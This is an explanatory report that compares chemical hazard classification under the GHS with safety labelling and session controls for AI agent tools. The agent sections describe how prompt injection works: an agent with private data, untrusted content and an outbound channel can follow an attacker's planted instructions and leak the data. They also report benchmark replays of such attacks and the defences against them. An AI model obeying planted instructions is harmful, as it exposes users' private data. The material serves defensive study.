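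**Recovery time** is the most promising of the three for loss of data and loss of service, and the United Nations criteria provide a direct precedent. Under them, eye effects that clear within 7 days can go in a milder sub-category than effects that take up to 21 days. Damage that has not fully cleared by the end of the observation period, normally 21 days, counts as serious. The tester only has to show that the damage was still there when the period ended, because proving it permanent would be impossible.

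A test for a deletion tool could follow the same pattern. The tester deletes a file, immediately starts the documented recovery procedure and records when the file is back. The mildest category might cover files the user can restore within an hour, the next might cover files that can be restored within 7 days with an administrator's help, and the most severe might cover files still missing after 7 days. These limits are illustrative, and vendors could agree on others that are just as arbitrary as the 300 mg/kg limit chemical regulators agreed on.

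The procedure would have to specify who attempts the recovery and by what route, since results in the browser trials differed by route. It would also make tools with a short recovery window look safer than they are. A file that an agent deletes on Monday may be easy to restore that day but gone by the time anyone looks for it, so the label should include how long the recoverable copy lasts.

Disclosure has no good numeric measure, so a condition may work better, such as whether the tool can send data only to a fixed list of recipients, to anyone in the firm, or to anyone at all. This would be less precise than an LD50, but OSHA notes that the criteria for many chemical hazard classes are "semi-quantitative or qualitative" and need expert judgement.

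## Combinations: mixtures of chemicals and sequences of actions

The categories so far grade a single substance or tool. But paints and detergents are mixtures, and an agent usually has several tools in a session. The GHS has detailed rules for working out the hazard of a mixture from its ingredients. Some of their logic applies to agents, but the arithmetic doesn't.

### How the GHS classifies a mixture

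The classifier tries three methods in order and stops at the first one the data allow. OSHA's *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)* sets them out for American workplaces:

1. **Test data.** If a laboratory has tested the complete mixture, the result decides the category.
2. **Bridging principles.** If nobody has tested the mixture, but there are enough data on its ingredients and on similar mixtures, the classifier can carry a result across. For example, a manufacturer that has tested one batch of weedkiller can assume the next batch is equally toxic, unless it has reason to think the batches differ significantly.
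3. **Calculation.** Otherwise the classifier estimates the hazard from the ingredients.

Cancer, mutations in germ cells and harm to reproduction are exceptions. For these, the classifier normally goes by the ingredients even if someone has tested the whole mixture.

The calculation for acute toxicity uses this formula:

100/ATEmix = Σ Cᵢ/ATEᵢ

- **ATEmix** is the acute toxicity estimate for the mixture, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.
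- **Cᵢ** is the concentration of ingredient *i*, as a percentage of the mixture.
- **ATEᵢ** is the acute toxicity estimate for ingredient *i*, which is its LD50 if one is available.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for all the relevant ingredients, normally those that make up at least 1% of the mixture. Under the United Nations text, the classifier leaves out ingredients presumed not to be toxic, such as water and sugar.

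If a liquid is 90% water and 10% an ingredient with an estimate of 100 mg/kg, the right-hand side is 10/100, or 0.1, so ATEmix is 100/0.1, or 1,000 mg/kg. That puts the liquid in category 4 (300 to 2,000 mg/kg), although the pure ingredient is in category 3. The result makes sense because 1,000 mg of the liquid contains 100 mg of the ingredient.

If a second ingredient with a toxicity estimate of 400 mg/kg replaces some of the water and makes up 20% of the mixture, it adds 20/400, or 0.05. The total rises to 0.15, and the mixture's estimate falls to about 667 mg/kg. The mixture is more toxic but still in category 4.

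When ingredients of unknown toxicity make up more than 10% of the mixture, the classifier subtracts their percentage from the 100 in the formula. If 75% of the original liquid were an untested substance, the estimate would be 25/0.1, or 250 mg/kg, which is category 3. The label would also have to state that 75% of the mixture is of unknown toxicity.

The formula assumes that each ingredient contributes in proportion to its amount and potency and that none changes the effect of another, which chemists know can be false. OSHA requires classifiers to consider any available information about synergy, where ingredients do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. The European Union's rules, reproduced in REACHOnline's *Classification criteria for mixtures*, warn that some substances can damage organs at concentrations below 1% when certain other ingredients are present.

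### Why the order of calls matters

This kind of interaction is normal for agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a supplier a thank-you note and then check a figure in the payroll spreadsheet. The note can't contain anyone's salary, because the agent sends it before opening the spreadsheet. If the agent checks the spreadsheet first, the note could contain the whole payroll.

Each call can be harmless on its own, at least if the firm runs the model on its own computers. The danger is that the second call can use what the first call leaves in the model's working text. A sum is the same in any order, so no version of the additivity formula could distinguish the safe session from the dangerous one.

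The other two GHS methods don't help much either. Testing the whole mixture works for a paint company, which can test one recipe and sell it for years, but users assemble their own sets of tools and change them whenever they like. With 50 tools there are 2,450 ordered pairs of different tools and 117,600 ordered triples. Bridging is more promising. Adding a clock to a tested set of tools probably changes nothing, while adding a web search might change a great deal. But the client can't distinguish these cases without information about which capabilities are dangerous together.

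### The lethal trifecta

The best-known answer comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

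Language models follow instructions in the material they read, and they can't reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. An agent that can access private data, read text from strangers, and send data out may therefore follow a stranger's instructions and send that person the private data. If the agent lacks any one of these capabilities, this kind of theft fails.

The three capabilities usually come from different tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools and confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of the capabilities, but only 2 had all three. Even a toolmaker who labels a file reader perfectly can't know whether the user will install a web search tool and an email tool beside it. Willison similarly writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases reported in their own products but can't protect people who mix tools themselves.

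Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* applies the idea by limiting an agent to no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. The first two properties resemble Willison's, but the third covers changing state as well as communicating externally. An agent that reads web pages and can delete a firm's confidential records would break Meta's rule even if it couldn't send them anywhere.

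Both rules address attacks, but accidents require fewer capabilities. An agent that has opened the payroll and can send email might attach the wrong spreadsheet even when no attacker is involved. A client that responded only when all three capabilities were present would miss this risk.

Counting the tools in a session also flags too many sessions. Email access alone can supply private data and strangers' text, and most email assistants can also send messages. A client that blocked every session with this combination would block most email assistants before they had done anything. Tracking what the agent has actually read is more useful.

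### Marking a session

In the simplest version, the client keeps two flags for each session, one for private data and one for untrusted content. Both are off at the start. When a tool returns private data, the client turns on the first flag and leaves it on until the session ends. While it is on, the user must approve any call that could send data out. The agent can therefore send the thank-you note without approval before it opens the payroll, but needs approval afterwards.

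*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise version built at Microsoft. The system attaches labels to the data that tools return, and a label can list who may read that data. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the payroll, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a contract. Once the agent has read both, only Ben and Chloe may receive what it writes. Before sending an email, the system checks the recipients against that list. A separate rule allows consequential actions only if untrusted content has not influenced them. With suitable policies, the system stopped every prompt-injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark.

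The drawback is that reading data restricts what the agent can do next. If it reads one message that only the user and Ana may see, and another that only the user and Dev may see, it can no longer reply to Ana or Dev without approval. Costa and colleagues reduce this problem by storing some results in sealed variables, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the contents. *SPIDES* (2026) extends the method to agents that operate web browsers, and asks the user to approve calls that break the rules.

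Marking sessions can still reduce interruptions overall. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found this on AgentDojo by counting the approvals needed for the tasks that an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini model completed.

| Method | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential call | 48.2 |
| Ask only when the session's labels break a rule | 32.4 |
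| The same, with sealed variables | 18.8 |

The second method completed as many tasks as the first, and the third completed about as many. The savings come from calls that the software can show to be safe, such as an email to someone already allowed to read everything in it. But the experiments assume correctly labeled data and trustworthy tools, which are much easier to ensure in a benchmark than in an ordinary firm's shared folders.

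### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler session rule on logs of 2,158 earlier agent runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 1,046 came from AgentDojo and 1,112 from tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent encountered planted instructions in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 had no attack.

For each recorded call, Waghmare and Sufi worked out whether a given rule would have required approval. The read/write rule requires approval before any call that changes data. The session-aware rule requires it for calls rated R2 or higher on their reversibility scale. Once the session has read data, this rule also raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list, which was empty in this test.

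The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, and the researchers could tie 29 of these to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions flagged, out of 29 | Approval points in runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware | 29 | 1,904 |
| Web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Every web visit treated as R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

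The session-aware rule caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and added only nine approval points, an increase of about 0.5%. But Waghmare and Sufi caution that the whole gain depends on how they modelled web reading. Fetching a page sends a request to an outside computer, and that request can carry data. When they treated web visits as ordinary reads instead, the number caught fell to 18, the same as under the read/write rule. All 11 extra cases also came from one part of AgentDojo, its simulated Slack workspace.

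The last row of the table further weakens the case for session memory. Treating every web visit as R4, whatever the agent had read before, caught the same 29 actions. Session memory only reduced the number of approval points, by seven in the runs without an attack and by 35 in the runs with one. Most of the benefit in this test seems to come from recognising that a web read can also send data, which a toolmaker could state on an ordinary label.

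The replay can't be used to estimate how much harm the rule would prevent. Nobody reran the agents, so the count includes calls that came after ones a user might have refused, and a refusal could have changed everything that followed. The result is consistent with Kolluri's larger savings, because Kolluri and colleagues let the software waive approval for consequential calls that comply with the policy, whereas Waghmare and Sufi use the session's history only to add approvals.

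### What a tool's label should state

To follow either kind of session rule, a client needs to know what each tool can take in and send out. Four statements would cover most of this information. The entries below are illustrative.

| Statement | File reader | Web page fetcher | Email sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it return private data? | Yes | No, if it fetches only public pages | No |
| Can it return text written by outsiders? | Yes, if the folder holds their documents | Yes | No |
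| Can it send data outside? | No | Yes, in the request | Yes |
| Which argument sets the destination? | None | The page address | The recipients |

"Read" and "send" need separate entries because a tool such as the web fetcher can do both in one call. A read-only label hides the sending, which is what mattered in the replay. The last row specifies which argument holds the destination, so the client can compare the actual destination with a list of approved ones.

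The Model Context Protocol's hints don't cover confidentiality, and its open-world hint combines the second and third statements. The protocol's maintainers explain that this hint concerns both where a tool reaches and what its output might bring back. A web fetcher and a send-only email tool therefore get the same value, although only the web fetcher brings strangers' text into the session. Some of the open proposals for new annotations would separate these properties.

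An unlabelled tool is a bigger problem in a set of agent tools than an untested ingredient is in a GHS mixture. The GHS formula can adjust for ingredients of unknown toxicity that make up 20% of a mixture, but one unknown tool among 20 may be the only one that can send data out. The client would do better to assume an unlabelled tool has all three of Willison's capabilities.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, requires the application to declare each tool's effects and classify each data source. Even if these labels are correct, its checks hold only if the tools have no undeclared effects.

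### What a fixed label can't carry

Calls to the same tool can return data that differs in sensitivity and trustworthiness. A file reader can open the payroll or the canteen menu, and *Agenra* points out that a search tool from a trusted company can return text written by an attacker. These differences have to be recorded with each result. Costa and colleagues attach labels to whole results or to individual fields within them, and the MCP interest group is considering whether to allow annotations on tool responses as well as on tools.

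Only the client, or other software that sees every call in the session, can keep a record of what the agent has already read. A server that handles the email would not normally have data showing that another company's server supplied the payroll five minutes earlier.

Whether an agent should release private data often depends heavily on the situation. For example, the user may want it to send the payroll to the firm's outside accountant. Kolluri and colleagues therefore have the user approve each call that releases private data. For untrusted sources, they let the user vouch for a source once, so an agent working through a ten-item to-do list from an email needs one approval instead of ten.

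**Where information goes after the session.** An agent might summarise the payroll in a notes file on Monday, and a new session might open that file on Tuesday with both marks off. The summary may share no sentences with the original. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a benchmark of 400 scenarios for tracing how information exerts influence through paraphrase, through the agent's later choices, and across sessions or agents. To recognise the notes as private on Tuesday, the client would have to save the private-data mark with the file, and any other client that opened the file would have to recognise the mark.

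## Who assigns the label, and whether classifiers agree

A client can track private data through a session only if someone has labelled the tools correctly. Toolmakers can label their own tools using published criteria, a method chemical regulators call self-classification, or an authority can publish a registry of particular tools and their labels. Chemical regulators use both methods, and their records show how often competent classifiers disagree.

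### Criteria for everything, lists for a few substances

Morita and Morikawa (2011), in *Expert Review for GHS Classification of Chemicals on Health Effects*, describe the GHS as a self-classification system. The company that makes or imports a chemical gathers the data, applies the criteria and writes the label.

The best argument for this arrangement is probably scale. The European Union has a little over 4,400 official classifications, while its public inventory covers about 350,000 substances, according to the National Law Review. Most products are mixtures, so a complete list would also need an entry for every paint and detergent, and a new one whenever a manufacturer changed a recipe. A manufacturer that applies criteria can label a product the day it goes on sale.

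The EU keeps an official list of classifications for the chemical hazards it considers most serious, mainly cancer, genetic mutations, reproductive harm and airway allergies. These classifications bind every company. Where the list has no entry, companies classify the chemicals themselves.

Official lists also have faults. In *Regulatory list classifications vs. classification based on reliable published data*, Wells, Schramm and Sica used published studies to classify more than 600 listed substances, then compared the results with the lists of the EU, Turkey, Japan, China, Korea and Malaysia. Many of their classifications were more severe than the official ones, and every list omitted a significant number of hazards they found in the data. They recommend treating a listed classification as a minimum where the law allows. All three work for SAP, a software company that supplies this kind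 of classification, so they have an interest in the result.

Lists also need upkeep. In July 2026, Japan's government published classifications for 142 substances, 83 of which were revisions or reviews of earlier entries, according to CIRS Group's *Japan NITE Releases FY2025 GHS Classification Results for 142 Substances* (2026).

### Conflicting labels in the European inventory

Companies in the EU must notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) of their classifications, and ECHA publishes most of them in the inventory. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that ECHA does not check their accuracy.

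By March 2013, ECHA had received 5.8 million notifications for 122,000 substances. About 25% of the substances had conflicting classifications, according to *Classification and Labelling Inventory*, a presentation by an ECHA officer (Atlason, 2013). In 2021, 78.4% of 205,900 substances had only one self-classification, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). The share with conflicts had therefore fallen to about 22%, but the number of substances with conflicts had risen from roughly 30,000 to 44,000.

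Even the 78.4% probably overstates agreement, because a substance that only one company has notified can't have a conflict. The European Commission also cites a 2017 study in which 59% of companies had multiple notified classifications for a single substance. This is a share of companies, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures.

Some of the conflicts are legitimate, because two companies may sell the same substance with different impurities or in different physical forms. Atlason adds that companies may have different data or disagree about what the data mean, and that errors, such as a wrong hazard statement, are also common. But DGUV notes that the inventory doesn't normally show the reason for a discrepancy, so a buyer who finds two labels for one solvent may not be able to tell whether the products differ or one of the labels is wrong.

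EU law requires notifiers of the same substance to make every effort to agree. In January 2013, ECHA opened an anonymous online discussion room for each substance to help them do this, and expected the entries to converge over time. Judging by the 2021 figure, they seem to have converged only slowly. Under newer rules outlined by ECHA (2025), the inventory will include notifiers' names and their reasons for departing from the most severe classification. This seems more promising than the discussion rooms, since it would help readers tell whether a classification differs because of an impurity or a mistake.

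Companies follow official classifications much more consistently. When ECHA compared companies' notifications with the binding entries for substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, about 97% of the notifications complied, according to the trade site CosmeticOBS. A binding list can therefore produce uniform labels, but this agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because the companies were copying the list rather than judging the evidence themselves.

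### Four official lists compared

Official lists also disagree with one another. *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Goh and Mokhtar, 2020) compared four of them.

| List | Chemicals | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 4,251 | Yes |
| Japan | 1,407 | No |
| Malaysia | 229 | Yes |
| New Zealand | About 5,000 | Yes |

The comparison used Malaysia's list as the reference because it was the shortest, and covered only carcinogenicity, mutagenicity (damage to the genes of reproductive cells) and reproductive toxicity. Of the 229 chemicals on Malaysia's list, 147 were relevant. The next table gives the share of chemicals with identical classifications.

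| Hazard class | All four lists | Malaysia and EU | Malaysia and Japan | Malaysia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenicity | 54% (77 of 143) | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Mutagenicity | 66% (96 of 146) | 99% | 75% | 83% |
| Reproductive toxicity | 37% (53 of 145) | 99% | 46% | 73% |

These figures are low given that all four authorities were using GHS criteria. The exception is the near-perfect match between Malaysia and the EU, but they probably didn't reach it independently. Yazid and colleagues suggest that Malaysia, which had limited technical resources, may have drawn on other countries' lists. Japan differed most often. For reproductive toxicity, the four classifications did not all match for 92 chemicals, and Japan alone differed on 52 of them.

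The study has several limits:

- **Missing chemicals.** If a chemical was absent from another country's list, the researchers kept it in the comparison and assumed that the country had not classified it yet. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be a gap in a list.
- **Merged categories.** They treated categories 1, 1A and 1B as one, which hides disagreement about whether a chemical is a known or a presumed carcinogen.
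- **Choice of hazards.** All three classes depend heavily on expert judgement. Lists would probably agree better on flammability, which has a measured cut-off.
- **Denominators.** The percentages leave out chemicals on which Malaysia matched nobody, such as formaldehyde for carcinogenicity. Counting all 147 chemicals lowers the match between Malaysia and the EU for carcinogenicity from 98% to about 95%.

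The 54% for carcinogenicity also makes agreement look better than it was, because at least 58 of the 77 matches were chemicals that no country classified as a carcinogen. At least one country classified each of the remaining 89 or so chemicals as a carcinogen, and all four lists agreed on no more than 19 of those, or about one in five.

These differences could put conflicting labels for the same chemical in one workplace, as Yazid and colleagues point out. The EU classifies an industrial borate salt as a suspected carcinogen, while Japan's list leaves it unclassified for lack of data. Because Japan's list is not binding, one importer there could copy the EU warning and another could leave it off.

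### Why experts disagree about the same criteria

Yazid and colleagues attribute disagreement between classifications more to data and judgement than to countries adopting different parts of the GHS, which they consider a minor cause. The GHS accepts any reliable data and does not specify where classifiers should look for it. Morita and Morikawa, who had worked on classification reviews for the OECD and in Japan, consider different data sources the main cause.

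For many health hazards, the classifier must then weigh all the evidence, including conflicting studies. The GHS has no formula for this and does not define who counts as an expert. In the Japanese cases below, a reviewer questioned the first classification.

| Substance | First classification | After review | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimony trioxide | Mild eye irritant | Not classified | A newer test found no irritation |
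| Hydroquinone | Presumed reproductive toxicant | Not classified | The original studies dated from 1955 to 1964, and modern tests were negative |
| Styrene | Suspected carcinogen | Not classified | Reviewers attributed the human cancers to another chemical and the mouse tumours to a process specific to mice |
| Ethylene glycol | Presumed reproductive toxicant | Not classified | The effects occurred at high doses, and people process the chemical differently from rats |

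The antimony case was a failure to find the right document, which a shared file of evidence would have prevented. The styrene case was harder because the experts had the studies but disagreed about what they meant. They settled the classification only after much discussion.

The ethylene glycol decision also relied partly on "negligible concern" at current human exposure levels. That is a judgement about risk, although Morita and Morikawa themselves say that experts should classify by hazard. A reviewer who considered only hazard might have kept the warning.

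### The global list that nobody has written

A single worldwide list would remove the conflicts between countries, at least for the substances on it. UNITAR raised the idea with the UN sub-committee in 2008, after finding that four existing lists classified toluene, a common solvent, differently. The sub-committee began discussing a list in December 2009, and by 2017 most of its experts and industry representatives supported a non-binding version. According to the official report of a 2018 session, the sub-committee did not discuss the subject there.

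According to García Couto, the sub-committee's programme for 2025 and 2026 still describes the task as "assessing the possible development" of a list. That assessment has been delayed. The Compliance Center's *UN Postpones the 49th Session of the GHS* (2025) reported that the United Nations ran short of cash and staff and moved the business of the December 2025 session to July 2026.

Yazid and colleagues attribute the slow progress to the lack of a clear mechanism for producing the list, and they propose starting with chemicals that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. Existing binding lists are presumably another obstacle, because countries that have them would need to change their entries or explain why they differ. A registry of agent tools might similarly be easier to start before vendors have built incompatible ones.

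### Hints and contracts

Self-classification is already the norm for agent tools, since toolmakers fill in the four hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). But MCP has no penalty for a wrong hint, whereas EU law requires companies to classify their chemicals, and ECHA can refer a wrong label to national enforcement authorities.

The protocol's designers argued about this before they adopted the hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's title. The designers compromised by calling all the annotations hints, requiring clients to treat them as untrusted by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

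The Model Context Protocol maintainers now ask whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint can help inform a decision even if some servers get it wrong, but a contract is useful only if it is true, so it needs enforcement, such as an access control or a sandbox.

For example, a toolmaker might label a file tool "read-only" when it can delete files. If the client relies on the label, it may skip the confirmation and the user may lose a file. If the operator gives the tool an account that can only read files, the deletion will fail regardless of the label. The maintainers advise developers to use hints like this label for the user's convenience, and to rely on controls such as account permissions for safety guarantees.

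Spahr-Summers's question has a partial answer, because the two labeling errors have very different consequences. A tool wrongly marked as destructive causes an unnecessary prompt, while a tool wrongly marked as read-only may cause an unapproved deletion. A client can therefore accept a destructive label from any server, but accept a read-only label only from a server it trusts. This makes labels from untrusted servers safe to use, but they can't reduce the number of prompts.

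Even an honest toolmaker can mislabel a tool by misreading the definition of "destructive" or forgetting that an argument allows overwriting. The EU inventory likewise has many unintended conflicts.

### How many tools carry labels

Three measurements from 2026 give very different answers:

- *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 18%.
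- *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found them on 41% of 2,766 tools, from servers drawn at random from the official MCP registry, a directory of servers.
- Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found at least one hint on 74% of 98,291 tools, and all four hints on 62%. They counted every tool on the remote servers they could reach through the same official registry.

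The differences come largely from what each study counted. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census. If that publisher annotated everything, coverage among the other publishers' tools would be about 53%. In the random draw, 72 servers annotated all their tools and 122 annotated none, so a few large servers can change overall coverage considerably. Compared with the random draw, hand-picked samples overstate coverage by about 17 percentage points because they contain many of the protocol's well-maintained reference servers.

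High coverage can also hide a lack of useful warnings. Trofimov and Novikov found a destructive hint that applied to the tool in only 12.9% of cases. Tools that most need a label may be the least likely to have one. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and estimated that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 43% to 88%).

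### How many labels are wrong

Wrong labels are harder to count than missing ones, because someone has to establish what each tool really does. The closest count comes from Yao and colleagues, who paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 41 applications and development kits. In 5.4% of the pairs, the tool declared itself read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step. A tool's declaration doesn't depend on the application, so about one in 20 destructive tools had a falsely reassuring label. When they added tools that their automated search had missed, the figure rose to at least 10.6%.

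Some of these errors may be disagreements about what "destructive" means, but the study doesn't separate those from mistakes. Yao and colleagues count any tool that can send messages as destructive, so a toolmaker who followed the protocol's wording and marked an email tool as non-destructive would be counted as wrong.

The same difficulty applies to any comparison of hints with another set of labels, including Waghmare and Sufi's comparison with their own draft registry. A mismatch shows that at least one label is wrong or that the definitions differ, but it doesn't show which.

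Directories could catch some errors before users encounter them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose plain-language descriptions don't match their code. It recommends making consistency a condition of publication and having clients demote or disable tools that don't behave as declared. A similar check on annotations could start with easy cases, such as a "read-only" tool whose code contains a delete command.

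### A registry of 536 tools

A registry would let a client trust one careful classifier instead of thousands of toolmakers, and would cover tools whose makers supplied no labels. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry of 536 tools, which they wrote and audited with the help of AI, is an early attempt. Each entry has a class, a written reason and links to evidence about the server.

Sufi, one of the two authors, then reviewed a sample of 150 tools alone. He rated the first nine himself, with explanations, though one rating followed an AI recommendation. For another 139, he approved an AI system's proposed ratings in batches. He left two payment tools unrated because there was too little evidence about how they worked.

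Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft registry, 67 were more severe and 6 were less severe. The totals for each class show where the largest changes were.

| Class | Draft registry, 150 tools | Review, 148 tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 29 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 26 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 26 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 65 |

The "restorable" class almost disappeared, and the "irreversible" class nearly doubled. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences to assumptions about who might have seen a change, who can reverse it, and whether a possible failure should count. The R1 criterion requires a judgement on the first two, so it probably needs the most work.

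The 51% match does not measure the registry's accuracy, because nobody independently established the correct labels and the review had errors too. For instance, the AI system recommended R0 for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so the match rate for the full registry could be quite different.

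The figure also does not measure agreement between independent classifiers. The only reviewer had helped create the system and saw a suggested answer for almost every tool. These conditions would normally increase agreement, so a match rate of only half is a reason for concern about the criteria. Waghmare and Sufi state that the review was not an agreement study and that the three-person experiment they first proposed has not taken place.

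Even an accurate registry would cover only a small part of the market, and its entries can go out of date when toolmakers change their code. The EU's combination of methods may suit agent tools better. Toolmakers would label all their tools, and a registry would set the least severe label allowed for those that are most widely used or could do the most damage. Each registry entry would have to name the tool version that the classifier examined.

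### A study that would measure agreement

Yao and colleagues offer a partial template for assigning labels. Two AI models from different companies labelled 366 tools using a written guide and the source code, without access to each other's labels. In 89% of cases, their labels agreed on whether a tool was destructive.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most of the tools were destructive. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

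κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.70 for the "destructive" label, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. It was 0.93 when the models identified what confirmation step a tool had. They could do that by tracing the code, whereas "destructive" requires a judgement about what is reversible. Classifiers will probably label more consistently when the criteria refer to something they can look up.

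Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the AI labels and settled their differences by discussion. They were sure about 56 of the tools, and for 51 of those they agreed with the AI on whether the tool was destructive. For the other five, the AI label was "destructive" and the people judged the action reversible or harmless. The study reports only their joint labels, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree before discussing them.

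Correcting for chance matters even more when a hazard is rare. Suppose two classifiers examine 300 tools and each marks 15 as able to move money, but only five tools are marked by both. They agree on 280 of the 300 tools, or 93%, but kappa is only about 0.30. The raw figure is high because both left most of the tools unmarked, much as the four chemical lists matched mainly on substances that were not labeled carcinogens on any of them.

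Waghmare and Sufi say that a proper study would need a fixed rule about which effects count, enough evidence about each tool, and ratings collected before any discussion. A workable design could have these steps:

1. **Draw the tools at random.** Choose about 300 from a public directory, with no more than one from each publisher, and record the exact version. If two classifiers agreed on 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Rare hazards would need an additional sample.
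2. **Recruit independent classifiers.** At least three people should label each tool. They should include toolmakers and staff from companies that build clients, but nobody who wrote the criteria or the tool.
3. **Hide the other labels.** Classifiers should not see the toolmaker's annotations, any AI suggestion or one another's answers until they have finished.
4. **Vary the evidence.** For half the tools, everyone gets the same source code, documentation and description of the setting. For the other half, each classifier finds the evidence alone. The difference in agreement would show how much of the problem comes from data and how much from judgement.
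5. **Record each hazard class separately.** For each class, the classifier gives a category or answers "not enough evidence". A single overall rating would hide whether people disagree about disclosure, deletion or money.
6. **Report more than one number.** Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but allows several classifiers and missing answers, and can treat a confusion between neighbouring categories as less serious than one between the mildest and the most severe. The results should also show which pairs of categories people confuse.

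Agreement would not prove that the labels are accurate, since three people can share a misunderstanding. For a subset of the tools, testers should run the code in a disposable environment and compare its effects with the labels. These tests can prove that a tool can delete a file, but they can't rule out deletion with untested arguments. The researchers could also alter some tools in known ways and check whether the classifiers notice, as Yao and colleagues did with confirmation steps.

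AI models should label the same tools as a separate group of raters, because they are the only affordable way to classify a hundred thousand tools. High agreement between two models would, on its own, be weak evidence that their labels are correct, since both may make the same mistakes. The models' labels should be judged by how well they match the human labels and the effects observed in testing.

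## Partial adoption and translation between vocabularies

Two classifiers who agree about every tool can still publish different labels if one works for a company that uses the whole taxonomy and the other for a company that uses only part of it. The GHS allows governments to adopt some parts and not others, such as the criteria for flammable liquids but not those for damage to the ozone layer. Each part that an adopter can take or leave is called a "building block", and the blocks an adopter chooses make up its profile.

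The first editions of the GHS let countries choose their building blocks, but left unclear whether a block had to be a whole hazard class, such as acute toxicity, or could be a single category within one. The UN sub-committee of experts settled the question in December 2006, after more than a year of argument. The same answer would suit vendors that want to adopt only part of a taxonomy for agent actions.

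### The dispute over categories

In the United Nations paper *Éléments d'orientation sur l'approche modulaire du SGH* (September 2005), Canada's expert argued that regulators should be able to choose which hazard categories to adopt. Existing rules already left out some of the milder categories. Transport regulations did not cover category 2 flammable gases, and some consumer regulators did not label liquids that would fall in category 4 for flammability. Canada proposed that such regulators could keep their scope if they adopted categories in order, starting with category 1. For acute toxicity, a sector could use categories 1, 2 and 3, but not 1, 3 and 5. Canada also opposed splitting or combining categories, because either would create new cut-offs.

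Several experts agreed when the sub-committee met that December. Others thought the idea would "stretch flexibility too far" and work against harmonisation within sectors, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on its Tenth Session* (2005). Sectors here are areas of use, such as transport, workplaces or consumer products. They were presumably worried that two workplace regulators could both claim to apply the GHS and still warn workers about different chemicals.

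The experts were still divided over categories a year later, although by then they generally supported treating classes as building blocks. They could not agree on two parts of a French proposal and eventually adopted an amended text based on proposals from France and Canada, according to the United Nations report of the session.

### The rules agreed in 2006

The agreed text accepts that each category "can be seen as a building block", but restricts the choice:

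- **Cut-offs stay fixed.** An adopter can leave out a category but should not move its limits.
- **No gaps.** Whoever adopts a category should also adopt every more severe category in the class. Adopting a class therefore always includes category 1.
- **Merged sub-categories keep their names.** An adopter may merge adjacent sub-categories, such as 1A and 1B for carcinogens, if the label still shows the original name or number, as in "Category 1A/B". Adopters should not merge whole categories if the others would then need new numbers.

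A few categories can stand alone, including the one for harm to breastfed babies. They describe a different kind of effect from the numbered categories beside them, so they are not part of the severity ranking.

These rules adopted the principle that Canada's side supported and gave its opponents some protection against arbitrary choices. That protection is limited because all the rules are "should" clauses in a voluntary system. The text encourages all countries to use identical categories within each sector but does not require them to.

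### Why the sequence matters

A class with five categories has 2⁵ − 1, or 31, non-empty selections. If every selection must start at category 1 and have no gaps, only five remain: category 1 alone, 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 1–5. An adopter's profile for the class is then one number, the mildest category it uses.

Any two of these five selections also nest, meaning that one contains the other. Of the 465 pairs among the 31 unrestricted selections, only 180 nest.

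Nesting makes labels from different countries comparable. Suppose one country uses categories 1–3, another uses 1–5, and both have the same data. If a substance has a warning in both countries, its category is the same in both. If it has a warning in only one, that country is the one using 1–5, and the substance is in category 4 or 5. Without nesting, one country could use categories 1 and 3 and the other 2 and 4, and no substance would have a warning in both.

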